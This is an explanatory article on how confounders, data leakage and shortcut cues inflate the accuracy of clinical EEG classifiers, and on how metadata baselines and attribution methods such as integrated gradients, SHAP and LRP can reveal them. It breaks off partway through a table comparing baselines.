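# Using explanations to find data bias and improve robustness in clinical EEG machine learning

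## Clinical EEG models and the misleading cues in their data

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it mainly to diagnose epilepsy, but also to examine patients with confusion, coma, or sleep or memory problems. In *Clinically Calibrated Machine Learning Benchmarks for Large-Scale Multi-Disorder EEG Classification*, Samanta, Mewada and colleagues (2025) estimate that 20 to 30 million clinical EEGs are recorded worldwide each year. Neurologists read most of them by eye. This is slow, and they often disagree, so researchers have trained machine learning models to do part of the reading.

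A clinical EEG model learns from recordings labelled, for example, "epilepsy" or "healthy", and it picks up whatever separates the labelled groups. This may be a trace of the disease, but it may also be the patients' age, a drug they take, or the amplifier one hospital used. A model that depends on the amplifier can score very well until it is used elsewhere. Explanation methods, which are used to find out what a model's output depends on, offer one way to detect this problem.

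### What the electrodes record

A single neuron's electric field is far too weak to measure from outside the head. A scalp electrode picks up the summed activity of thousands or millions of neurons, mostly cells in the brain's outer layer that lie parallel and are active at the same moment. The summed signal is roughly 10 to 100 microvolts at the scalp. A routine clinical recording uses about 19 electrodes at standard positions (the international 10–20 system), takes around 250 readings a second from each, and lasts 20 to 30 minutes.

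Voltage is a difference between two points, so every EEG channel needs a second point, called the reference. Laboratories use a single midline electrode, the two earlobes, or the average of all electrodes as the reference. In a bipolar montage, each channel is instead the difference between two neighbouring electrodes. Switching the reference changes the size of the recorded waves and their distribution over the head, even though the brain activity is the same.

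EEG readers sort rhythms by frequency into five bands. The slowest is delta, which lies below 4 Hz. Theta runs from there up to 8 Hz, alpha from 8 to 13 Hz, and beta from 13 to 30 Hz, while anything faster counts as gamma. The exact boundaries vary slightly between authors. Alpha is strongest over the back of the head when a relaxed person closes their eyes. Delta and theta are normal in sleep and in young children, but a lot of either in an awake adult can be a sign of brain dysfunction.

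An artifact is any part of the recording that does not come from the brain. A blink produces a large, slow wave in the frontal channels. Tense jaw and neck muscles add fast activity that overlaps with beta and gamma. The heart's electrical field also reaches the scalp, and the mains supply adds interference at 50 or 60 Hz. An electrode with poor contact produces its own waves, which appear in every channel if it is the reference electrode. A narrow filter removes the mains interference. Analysts often remove eye and heart artifacts with independent component analysis, which splits the recording into a sum of separate sources so that they can delete the ones that look like a blink or a heartbeat.

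### The clinical tasks and the public recordings

The broadest task is to classify whole recordings as normal or abnormal. SCORE-AI, trained on 30,493 recordings from several Nordic centres, does this among other things. In seizure detection, a model marks where seizures occur in a long recording. Epilepsy can also cause brief spikes between seizures, but *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) reports a detection rate of only 40–50% for such discharges on a first routine EEG. A normal recording therefore does not rule out epilepsy, and some recordings labelled "normal" come from people who have it.

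For dementia, the usual task is to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people of similar age. The characteristic sign is slowing, meaning more delta and theta power and less alpha and beta. Chi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Electroencephalography for early Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, point out that slowing is not specific to Alzheimer's, because dementia with Lewy bodies also produces it. Depression is harder to detect; in *EEG-based Signatures of Schizophrenia, Depression, and Aberrant Aging*, models separated 240 inpatients with major depression from 245 healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 67.0%, where guessing gives 50%. After cardiac arrest, the task is to predict which comatose patients will recover.

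Much of the research on normal and abnormal EEG uses recordings from one hospital, Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* (Obeid and Picone, 2016) describes the clinical archive that the hospital has opened to researchers. A labelled part of that archive, the Temple University abnormal EEG corpus, has become a standard test. According to *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020), version 2.0.0 holds 2,993 recordings (1,521 normal and 1,472 abnormal) from 2,329 patients aged from 7 days to 96 years. The "abnormal" label covers epilepsy, stroke, depression, Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, so a high score on this corpus does not show that a model recognises any one illness.

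According to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025), a text-processing program extracted the labels from neurologists' reports, and students then checked them by hand. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization* (2017) reports 99% agreement between the neurologist's report and a second annotator on the training recordings of an earlier version of the corpus. This is good evidence that the labels were copied accurately, but weaker evidence that a second neurologist reading the traces afresh would have reached the same verdict. *Brain age revisited* warns that raters often disagree about pathology in EEG.

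Other collections vary widely in size. The Harvard Electroencephalography Database has more than 280,000 recordings from over 108,000 patients at four hospitals, according to Samanta and colleagues. The CHB-MIT database, often used to test seizure detection, has 198 seizures from 23 young patients. Temple's epilepsy corpus has 100 patients with epilepsy and 100 without, but *EEG-Bench* (2025) counts 1,651 recordings from the first group and 390 from the second. Dementia datasets tend to be small. A public one that recurs in recent work has one recording each from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy controls.

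### From hand-made features to foundation models

The oldest kind of model uses hand-made features. An analyst chooses which numbers to compute from each recording, such as the power in each frequency band, the irregularity of the signal, or how closely two channels move together. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of those numbers go with which label. Nahmias, Civillico and Kontson (2020), in *Deep learning and feature based medication classifications from EEG*, started from 570 such numbers. Every feature has a definition, which makes the model easier to inspect, but the model cannot use anything the analyst left out.

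A convolutional network finds its own patterns in nearly raw voltages. The 2017 Temple study mentioned above did little more to the signal than drop the first minute, clip extreme values at 800 microvolts and resample to 100 readings a second. How the network does its part is easiest to see in a very small one, which Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023) built for *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*. Its input X is four seconds of EEG, 21 channels by 1,000 time points. It holds 16 kernels, each a short template K of 21 channels by 19 time points (76 milliseconds). The network slides every kernel along the recording and computes at each time t how well the two match:

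match(t) = Σ K(c, s) · X(c, t + s), summed over all channels c and time offsets s.

The network sets negative matches to zero, takes the best match in each of 40 overlapping windows, and averages these into one number per kernel. It then multiplies the 16 numbers by 16 weights, adds them up, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the kernels and weights until that value fits the labels. One can inspect a network this small by printing its kernels, but this doesn't work for larger networks, which stack many such layers.

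Foundation models are large networks trained first on unlabelled EEG, where they learn to fill in stretches that their developers have hidden. The preprint *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) describes three: LaBraM, pretrained on about 2,500 hours of mixed recordings; CBraMod, on about 9,000 hours from the Temple archive; and REVE, on about 60,000 hours from about 25,000 people. After pretraining, the network turns any stretch of EEG into a list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers can then leave the network unchanged ("frozen") and train only a small classifier on top, or fine-tune it by continuing to train the whole network on the clinical task. *FEMBA* (2025) presents another model whose pretraining used Temple recordings, from 14,987 people. Pretraining can therefore build one hospital's habits into a model before it is trained on any diagnoses.

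Newer kinds of models do not always perform better. Nahmias and colleagues found that their feature-based and deep models performed about equally well, and Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which foundation models did no better than traditional ones on clinical monitoring, and sometimes did worse.

### Two ways of keeping score

Suppose 100 people take a test, 20 of them ill, and the model gives these answers:

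| | Model's answer: ill | Model's answer: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Actually healthy (80) | 8 | 72 |

The model correctly classifies 15 of the 20 ill people and 72 of the 80 healthy people, so its plain accuracy is 87%. But a model that calls everyone healthy would get 80% without identifying anyone who is ill. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of each class that the model classifies correctly. Here the shares are 75% and 90%, which average to 82.5%. The model that calls everyone healthy has a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

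The table depends on a threshold, because most models produce a score and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "ill". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient a higher score than a random control, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a patient and a control. The table shows that the patient scored higher in 1,080 of them (15 × 72) and the control in 40 (5 × 8). The order of the remaining pairs can't be known without the scores themselves, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.675 to 0.975. For SCORE-AI, Wang and colleagues report values from 0.89 to 0.96 on three test sets.

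A model can reach any of these figures by way of the disease or by way of the amplifier.

### Confounders, shortcuts and provenance

A confounder is a property, such as age, medication or hospital, that is associated with both the EEG signal and the diagnosis in a dataset. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but may not predict it where the model will be used. Provenance is how, where and with what equipment a signal was recorded and processed. It is usually harmless, but the preprint *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a danger in datasets where recording conditions correlate with diagnosis.

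In a hypothetical dataset, a memory clinic records its patients against the earlobes, and a university laboratory records healthy volunteers against the average of all electrodes. The choice of reference is part of each recording's provenance. The site is a confounder because it is associated with both the signal and the diagnosis. The amplitude pattern that each reference produces is a shortcut, because a network could separate patients from volunteers by that pattern alone and would then fail in a clinic that records everyone the same way. The presence of the pattern in the data does not establish whether a given network relies on it.

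Dementia becomes more common with age in the real world as well as in datasets, so a model that infers age from the EEG may keep some of its accuracy in a new hospital. But its output then looks like a finding about the brain when it partly reflects the patient's age, which the doctor already knew. SCORE-AI takes age, sex and a heart channel as explicit inputs, so nobody need mistake them for brain activity.

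### Five kinds of misleading cue

The first misleading cue is personal identity. People's EEGs differ in stable ways, as their voices do, and these differences can be larger than those between ill and healthy people. With 36 patients and 29 controls, some personal traits will be more common in one group by chance. A good score may therefore come from either a marker of disease or these traits, even when no person appears in both the training and test data. Lin and colleagues call this ambiguity the Identity Trap.

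Recording conditions include the reference, the amplifier, the filters and the sampling rate. Most recordings in the Temple abnormal corpus were sampled at 250 Hz, but some at 256 or 512 Hz, according to *Uncovering the structure of clinical EEG signals with self-supervised learning* (2020). Jochmann and colleagues excluded 67 recordings with unusual sampling rates because they suspected that these recordings also differed in other, unknown ways, but they did not test this.

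Demographic cues are mainly age and sex. Depression and Alzheimer's disease are more common in women and Parkinson's disease in men, so a network that can infer sex from EEG can use it to help predict all three diagnoses. Researchers can weaken these cues by matching their groups for age and sex, but of 97 Alzheimer's studies with healthy controls in *Systematic Review on Resting-State EEG for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Progression Assessment*, 65 matched the groups for age and only 27 for sex.

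Treatment can also affect the EEG. Nahmias and colleagues tested whether a model could identify from the EEG which antiseizure drug a patient's medical report mentioned. Among patients with abnormal recordings, their best model distinguished those on levetiracetam from those on no medication with 73% accuracy, and those on phenytoin from those on no medication with 71%. Some of this may reflect the illness being treated rather than the drug, but a direct drug effect is well documented. *Quantitative Pharmaco-Electroencephalography in Antiepileptic Drug Research* describes EEG slowing as typical of phenytoin and carbamazepine, and dementia models use slowing as a sign of disease. Anaesthetics cause a similar problem in coma, because if doctors sedate the sickest patients most deeply, a model can predict death from the effects of sedation on the EEG.

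Artifacts can also mislead a model, even one that predicts something as simple as sex. Jochmann and colleagues found that the heartbeat influenced such a network's decisions. But artifacts are not always misleading. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions sleep models that used eye movements in the outer channels, and eye movements do vary with sleep stage.

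The kinds of misleading cues overlap in practice. According to *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, standard electrodes often fit poorly on coarse or curly hair. Poor signal quality can therefore be a proxy for a patient's ethnic background.

### What an explanation explains

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually some data, and describes what the model's output depends on. The description is often an attribution, a score for how much each channel, moment or frequency contributed to one prediction. Zhou and colleagues call explanations of single predictions local and explanations of a model's overall behaviour global. A neurologist who asks why the model called a recording abnormal needs a local explanation. If a developer wants to know whether the model uses muscle activity across thousands of recordings, a few striking cases are not enough,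 and the explanation has to be global.

Explaining a model's prediction is different from explaining a disease. An explanation can correctly show that a dementia model depends on extra theta power, but the theta may come from Alzheimer's disease, Lewy bodies, a drug or drowsiness. Finding out which requires evidence from outside the model.

Zhou and colleagues also write that an interpretable EEG model is one whose inner workings conform to physiological principles. This conflates whether an explanation is faithful to the model with whether the model is physiologically plausible. If a model relies on the heartbeat, a faithful explanation will identify the heartbeat, however odd that looks to a physiologist, and an explanation that identifies a plausible brain rhythm instead is wrong.

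People who build and study clinical EEG models want accuracy, robustness and physiological understanding. An accurate model gives correct answers on patients like those in its data, and a robust one keeps giving correct answers when the patients, equipment or hospital routines change. Physiological understanding means learning something true from the model about what a disorder does to the brain.

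## Checking the data and the train-test split first

An explanation method describes whatever a model has learned, including shortcuts that work because the test is badly designed. Many misleading cues are easier to find in a dataset's spreadsheet than inside a network, so it makes sense to start there. The first check is who is in each class, and where, when and how the researchers recorded them. The second is how the data were split into training and test sets. The third is how well the metadata alone (everything in the spreadsheet except the EEG itself) predict the diagnosis.

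### Who is in each class, and where they come from

Suppose two hospitals contribute 500 people each. Site A has 400 patients and 100 controls, and site B has 100 patients and 400 controls. The rule "site A means patient" is right about 400 people at each site, so it is 80% accurate without any brain signal. Its accuracy depends entirely on the mix of people:

| | Site A: patients / controls | Site B: patients / controls | Accuracy of "site A means patient" |
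|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 80% |
| Classes balanced within sites | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% |
| Association reversed | 100 / 400 | 400 / 100 | 20% |

All three rows contain 500 patients and 500 controls, so the usual one-line description of a dataset would not distinguish them. Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't reveal the problem either. In the first row, the rule's balanced accuracy is also 80%, and its AUROC is 0.80 if ties count as half. Counting the patients and controls at each site reveals the problem.

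Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, a preprint about training depression classifiers that carry over between sites, pooled recordings from seven places:

| Site | Healthy controls | Patients with depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 92 |
| 2 | 186 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 216 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

The classes are nearly balanced overall, with 411 controls and 416 patients, but not within sites. Always guessing the more common class at each person's site would be correct for 754 of the 827 people, or 91%. Most of the recordings came from identical equipment, but this removes only one of the ways a network could distinguish the sites.

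Recording dates matter as well as recording sites. At Site 1, collaborators recorded the patients in one concentrated period, then recruited the healthy controls. Anything that changes over the months, such as the technician or the state of the electrodes, then correlates with the diagnosis. At Site 5, the team alternated patients and controls under the same conditions. Wong and colleagues deliberately kept Site 1 in the dataset to see what effect batch recording would have.

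Wong and colleagues' simplest model was a small network that received only summary features closely related to the power in each frequency band. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.819 in the Site 1 experiment with eyes open, slightly better than two pretrained foundation models (0.783 and 0.815). Its balanced accuracy was only 0.570 on people from a site not in its training data. They call this classic shortcut learning, and support this with plots where recordings cluster by site and the Site 1 patients lie apart from everyone else.

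The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The same model also fell from 0.738 to 0.526 in the Site 5 experiment, so batch recording can't account for the whole drop. The preprint is also unclear about whether the 0.819 was measured on people at Site 1 or on people at the other six sites while Site 1 was held out. If it was the other six, the shortcut was even easier, because predicting the more common class at each site would be correct for 95% of the people there.

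### Medication and electrode contact

A patient's state at the start of a recording includes any medication they have taken. The drug classifiers of Nahmias and colleagues did best on abnormal recordings, but the researchers also ran them separately on recordings that neurologists had judged normal, because a model could otherwise have appeared to detect the drug when it was detecting visible signs of epilepsy. Even on the normal recordings, the best model separated patients on phenytoin from those on no medication with 66.8% accuracy, and patients on levetiracetam with 62.9%. Telling the two drugs apart was harder, at 58.5% on normal recordings and 64.2% on abnormal ones. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, since each is the best result from seven models. A normal-looking EEG also does not rule out epilepsy, so part of the signal may still come from the illness.

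Psychiatric drugs raise the same problem. *Brainwaves under medication* (Szponar, Dzianok et al., 2026) reports class-specific signatures of psychotropic drugs in 24,000 EEGs. In a typical depression or schizophrenia dataset, most patients take such drugs and the controls do not. If every patient takes one and no control does, no analysis of that dataset alone can separate the effects of the drug from those of the disease. The spreadsheet therefore needs columns for the drug, the dose and the time since the last dose.

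Electrode contact varies between groups of people too. Some EEG caps use salt water to connect the scalp to the electrodes. According to *Systemic Racism in EEG Research*, African hair twists more and absorbs less liquid, so the salt water may conduct badly or collect around the electrode. *Hair me out* reports that conductive gel is also harder to get through thick or curly hair to the scalp.

A network could use the resulting noise as a cue. *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest* considers this especially problematic where selection bias also keeps underrepresented patients out of the data. Data cleaning can then remove more of the same people. *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity* points out that braids close to the scalp make a recording more likely to exceed the limits for repairing bad channels, and that studies seldom report such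 losses by race. Two groups that match at recruitment may therefore no longer match after artifact rejection, which is a good reason to recount them then.

Some people are left out of EEG datasets. *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation* notes that women who wear a hijab can take part in fewer studies because many of the researchers who fit the caps are men. *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* cites a review of 700 articles that found 78% of participants were White. With so few participants from other groups in the test data, a model could fail on them with little effect on its overall score. The paper that cites this review also recorded equally good signals from different racial groups, so recording practice can remove differences in signal quality between them.

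### How a model comes to recognise people

Data leakage means that information about the test data gets into the training. In EEG it usually happens because networks need many examples and patients are few, so researchers cut each recording into short segments. It goes like this:

1. Five minutes of EEG from one person yield 150 segments of two seconds, all labelled with that person's diagnosis.
2. The researcher shuffles the segments from everybody and sets aside a tenth for testing. About 135 of this person's segments end up in the training set and 15 in the test set.
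3. During training, the network picks up what the 135 segments have in common, such as the exact frequency of the person's alpha rhythm or the noise from a loose electrode, and links it to the label.
4. The 15 test segments have the same features, so the network gives the right label for them without having learned anything about the disease.

A subject-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all of a person's segments on one side.

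Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much the train-test split affects accuracy. They took five-minute recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment, and trained a previously published convolutional network without changing its design. When they shuffled two-second segments between the training and test sets, the network was 99.8% accurate. When they held out whole people, accuracy fell to 53.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, so it may have been no better than chance. The Alzheimer's patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, but even that difference evidently helped the network little. The result doesn't rule out signs of Alzheimer's disease in EEG, since they tried only one network,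 without tuning it, on fairly few people.

In the second experiment, on seizure detection in 14 patients, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop is smaller because every patient contributes segments both with and without seizures, so recognising the patient isn't enough to tell whether a segment contains a seizure.

Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 published studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG, and found only 17 that clearly avoided this kind of leakage. They counted a study as leaky if it described dividing recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping each person's segments in the same set, so some of the others may have avoided leakage without reporting it.

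Leakage can occur between whole recordings as well as short segments, if the same person is in both the training and test data. Lin and colleagues discuss a chronic-stress dataset of 70 recordings from 17 people. An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.9047 on it, but with the same people in both sets. With a subject-disjoint split, Lin and colleagues got 0.43 to 0.50 from three foundation models and five conventional ones, which is no better than chance. Fourteen of the 17 people have the same label on all their recordings, so a model that identifies the person can nearly always predict the label. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the 0.9047 was the best result from four random splits, and the worst was 0.67.

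### Six models on the same children

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) compared how leakage affects six models of different kinds. The data were recordings from 61 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 60 controls, cut into 4,173 four-second segments. Three standard classifiers received the power in five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes, and three networks received the filtered voltages. The researchers tested every model with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. They did this twice, once shuffling segments and once holding out whole children.

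| Model | Input | Accuracy, shuffled segments | Accuracy, held-out children | AUROC, held-out children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Band power | 73.8% | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| Support vector machine | Band power | 90.0% | 65.6% | 0.72 |
| Random forest | Band power | 86.3% | 65.1% | 0.70 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Voltages | 65.3% | 61.6% | 0.63 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | Voltages | 72.5% | 65.7% | 0.74 |
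| Convolutional network | Voltages | 75.2% | 72.7% | 0.72 |

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-made spectral features are highly vulnerable to leakage, whereas convolutional networks generalise to new children. The table supports the first claim much better than the second. On held-out children, the convolutional network has the same AUROC as the support vector machine. Its accuracy is higher, but it has a strong tendency to label segments as ADHD, correctly classifying 88.0% of the segments from children with ADHD but only 53.4% of those from controls. Its small drop on held-out children may just mean that it was poor at learning to recognise individual children, since it reached only 75.2% even when the same children were in the training and test sets. The network that fell from 99.8% to 53.0% on Alzheimer's disease was also convolutional.

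A second study of the same 121 children gives more reason to doubt the ranking in the table. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) found the reverse order, with a plain convolutional network reaching a balanced accuracy of 59.5% on held-out children and a combined convolutional and recurrent network reaching 73.2%. None of Aggul's comparisons between architectures was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

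The leakage itself replicated. Removing it lowered the balanced accuracy of Aggul's random forest from 95.6% to 61.0% on the children, and from 92.0% to 56.2% on a separate dataset of 100 adults with Parkinson's disease and 49 controls. Aggul also shows that cutting recordings into more pieces does little to make accuracy estimates more precise. The ADHD data yielded 15,014 overlapping two-second segments but only 121 independent observations, so the 95% confidence interval for the best network's balanced accuracy still ran from 65.6% to 80.4%.

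### Leakage through features and missing identities

Leakage can also inflate the accuracy of classifiers built on foundation models. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) used the pretrained network REVE to turn EEG segments into representations and trained a simple classifier on them. When they held out whole people, accuracy on three public schizophrenia datasets fell from 96.4% to 83.5%, from 98.3% to 73.1%, and from 88.8% to 59.4%. The highest score with leakage, 98.3%, came from the smallest dataset, which has only 14 patients and 14 controls.

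Racz and Csukly also demonstrated a kind of leakage that a subject-disjoint split does not prevent. They averaged the features over each recording, so each person was one row of data and could not be in both the training and test sets. They then chose the ten most useful features out of several hundred. With a few dozen people, some features will separate patients from controls by chance. If the researcher chooses features using the full dataset, the selection favors features that also separate the test people by chance. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing features using only the training people.

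The mistake is common. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found leakage in every study that selected features, and only eight studies (22%) had at least one analysis free of any leakage. Some studies had computed their features with a model fitted to the whole dataset. Any step that learns from data, including seemingly routine preparation, has to use only the training set.

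A subject-disjoint split also requires knowing which recordings come from the same person. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, points out that the 24 case folders of the CHB-MIT seizure database come from 23 children, because folder 21 is a later recording of the child in folder 1. Splitting by folder can therefore put that child in both the training and test sets. CAUEEG, a Korean dementia dataset, does not identify its patients. Zare used 1,187 of its recordings and had to split them by recording, then repeated the comparison on 172 recordings marked as free of overlap.

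### Why a clean split leaves confounders in place

Suppose the same 1,000 people from sites A and B are split into a training set of 800 and a test set of 200, with nobody in both. If the split preserves the proportions, the test set contains 80 patients and 20 controls from site A, and 20 patients and 80 controls from site B. A network that has learned to recognise site A's equipment, and labels everyone recorded on it as a patient and everyone else as a control, will classify 160 of these 200 people correctly, even though it was not trained on their data.

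The split ensured that the network couldn't have recognised anyone in the test set, but site is still correlated with diagnosis there, just as in training. Shuffling more carefully doesn't fix this, and recruiting more people in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading 80%. The same applies to age, medication and electrode contact, and to stable personal traits that happen to be more common among the patients. Because of such traits, Lin and colleagues audit what foundation models represent even after a subject-disjoint split.

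Combining public datasets can make this much worse. Zare trained a linear classifier to tell which of two datasets a recording came from, using the representations of each of five foundation models. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five, and fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels. If a researcher takes patients from one dataset and controls from the other, a model could therefore separate them perfectly by recognizing the dataset instead of the condition. The result doesn't establish which difference makes the datasets distinguishable, because they differ in equipment, processing, country and patients.

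### How well metadata alone predict the label

Training a simple classifier on the metadata alone, with the same split as the EEG model, measures how much a confounder could contribute. Useful inputs include age, sex, site, date, sampling rate, recording length and medication. The classifier's score is a more demanding baseline for the EEG model than 50%. With sites A and B as collected, the site code alone scores 80%, so an EEG model that scores 82% is two points better.

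Such baselines are still rare in EEG, so a good example comes from MRI. *Parcel2Progression* (2026), a preprint on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, reports scores of 0.56 and 0.58 for predicting the diagnosis from metadata confounders alone.

*NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), a preprint presenting a new foundation model, calculates how well seizures in CHB-MIT could be detected without access to the EEG signal. Knowing only whether a segment's recording contained a seizure anywhere would give an AUROC of 0.905. The best published model reached 0.921, and on an easier split.

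The arithmetic behind this is simple. Every seizure segment comes from a recording with a seizure, so all of them get the high score. Let f be the share of non-seizure segments that come from recordings with no seizure at all. A seizure segment outranks all of those and ties with the rest, which gives

AUROC = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

An AUROC of 0.905 therefore means that f is 0.81, so about four fifths of the non-seizure segments can be ruled out by which recording they come from. A model might do this from signs of drowsiness, medication or a badly placed electrode. Zare avoided much of this problem by drawing the non-seizure segments from the same recordings as the seizures.

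The ADHD data contain a less obvious example. After cleaning, the children with ADHD had an average of 38.2 usable segments each (SD 5.4), and the controls had 30.7 (SD 4.8). If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a random child with ADHD has more segments than a random control about 85% of the time, so the segment count alone would give an AUROC of about 0.85. The best of the six models reached 0.74 on individual segments, yet Geethapriya and Pattabiraman describe the variation in segment counts as minor. Their models received one segment at a time and so couldn't use the count, but a model that takes in whole recordings might.

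A high metadata baseline does not prove that an EEG model uses the shortcut, because the model may have learned to detect the disease independently. A model that scores below the baseline may still be using the shortcut. In the depression data, the site alone identifies the right class for 91% of people, so a network that recognises the site imperfectly could reach 80% accuracy without detecting the illness at all. A low baseline is reassuring only about the metadata that were recorded. If nobody recorded which patients had taken a sedative that morning, the baseline can't account for it, even though the sedative's effects may show in the EEG.

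## Computing which channels, moments and frequencies drive a prediction

A metadata baseline measures how well a model could perform by relying on a shortcut. Finding out what a particular trained network responds to requires examining the network itself, usually with an attribution method, which calculates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction. "Contribute" can be defined in several ways, and the choice of method determines which definition is used. Different definitions can give different numbers for the same network and recording.

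The choice of explanation method depends partly on access to the network. *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* (Martelli, Colella et al., 2026) separates methods that need a network's internal weights from methods that need only its inputs and outputs. A hospital testing a commercial product with secret weights can use only the second kind, changing the input and observing the output.

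In the formulas below, X is a recording and f(X) is the network's score for one class, such as "abnormal", before the network converts it into a probability. The score is better to use than the probability because probabilities close to 1 barely change when the score does. For example, a fall in the score from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982.

### Five definitions of contribution

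Occlusion replaces one part of the recording, such as a channel or a quarter of a second, and measures how far the score drops:

contribution of part i = f(X) − f(X with part i replaced).

Occlusion measures how much the prediction drops when only one part of the input is removed. It works on any model and takes one extra run per part, or 19 for 19 channels. The analyst chooses what replaces the removed part, usually zeros.

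Integrated gradients uses the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input value changes slightly. The analyst picks a baseline recording X′, often all zeros, and blends it gradually into the real one. Each input value's contribution is its average gradient along the way, times its distance from the baseline:

contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (X′ + α(X − X′)) dα.

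Software averages the gradients over perhaps 100 values of α. The contributions add up to f(X) − f(X′), the difference between the network's outputs for the real recording and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and a wrong total is a sign that the software used too few values. If the baseline is all zeros, the blends are copies of the recording at reduced amplitude, so the method assumes that the network's response to unnaturally faint EEG is meaningful.

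SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and noting how much the score rises when input i joins. SHAP averages this rise over every possible order:

contribution of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and S runs over all sets of the others. These contributions are complete too. The inputs outside S still need values, which usually come from a background set of other recordings, so "missing" means "replaced by somebody else's EEG". If the background set contains only controls from one hospital, part of the attribution may reflect that hospital. Even 19 channels have 524,288 subsets, so software approximates the sum. KernelSHAP samples subsets, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP take shortcuts through the network's internals.

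Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they sent:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the amount unit i sent to unit j.

LRP divides up the score itself, with each unit passing its relevance back in proportion to the contributions it received. If a unit has relevance 8 and received 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. If it received 3 and −2.9, it passes back 240 and −232, so practical versions add a small number to the denominator, the sum of the contributions, to keep it away from zero. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP needs no baseline, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes. But an input of exactly zero contributes nothing and gets no relevance, so LRP still treats zero volts as the absence of a signal. The standard rules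 also don't cover transformers, the design behind most EEG foundation models, because transformers multiply signals by one another. A variant called AttnLRP adds rules for this.

Grad-CAM comes from image recognition. The last convolutional layer of a network contains feature maps Aᵏ, each of which records where some pattern k occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient αₖ of the class score and adds them up:

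map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of where the evidence for the class lies, with evidence against it set to zero. It removes none of the input, so it needs no baseline. It works only if positions in the late layer it uses still correspond to positions in the recording. Many EEG networks merge their channels in an early layer, so the map can show which moments mattered but not which electrodes.

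### Why two correct methods can disagree

A toy network that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Occluding either input with a zero baseline reduces the output to 0, so each input gets a contribution of 6. The contributions total 12, twice the output.

Integrated gradients moves from (0, 0) to (2, 3) through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the change of 3 also gives 3. The two attributions sum to 6, which equals the output.

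Both results are correct. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone would lower the output by 6. The two drops count the same joint effect, so they need not add up to the output. Integrated gradients counts that effect once and divides the 6 between the two inputs. Occlusion shows what happens if an electrode falls off, but reporting what percentage of the score came from each electrode requires shares with a fixed total.

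The baseline matters as much as the method. Here are the contributions of x₁ and x₂ when "missing" means 0 and when it means 1:

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
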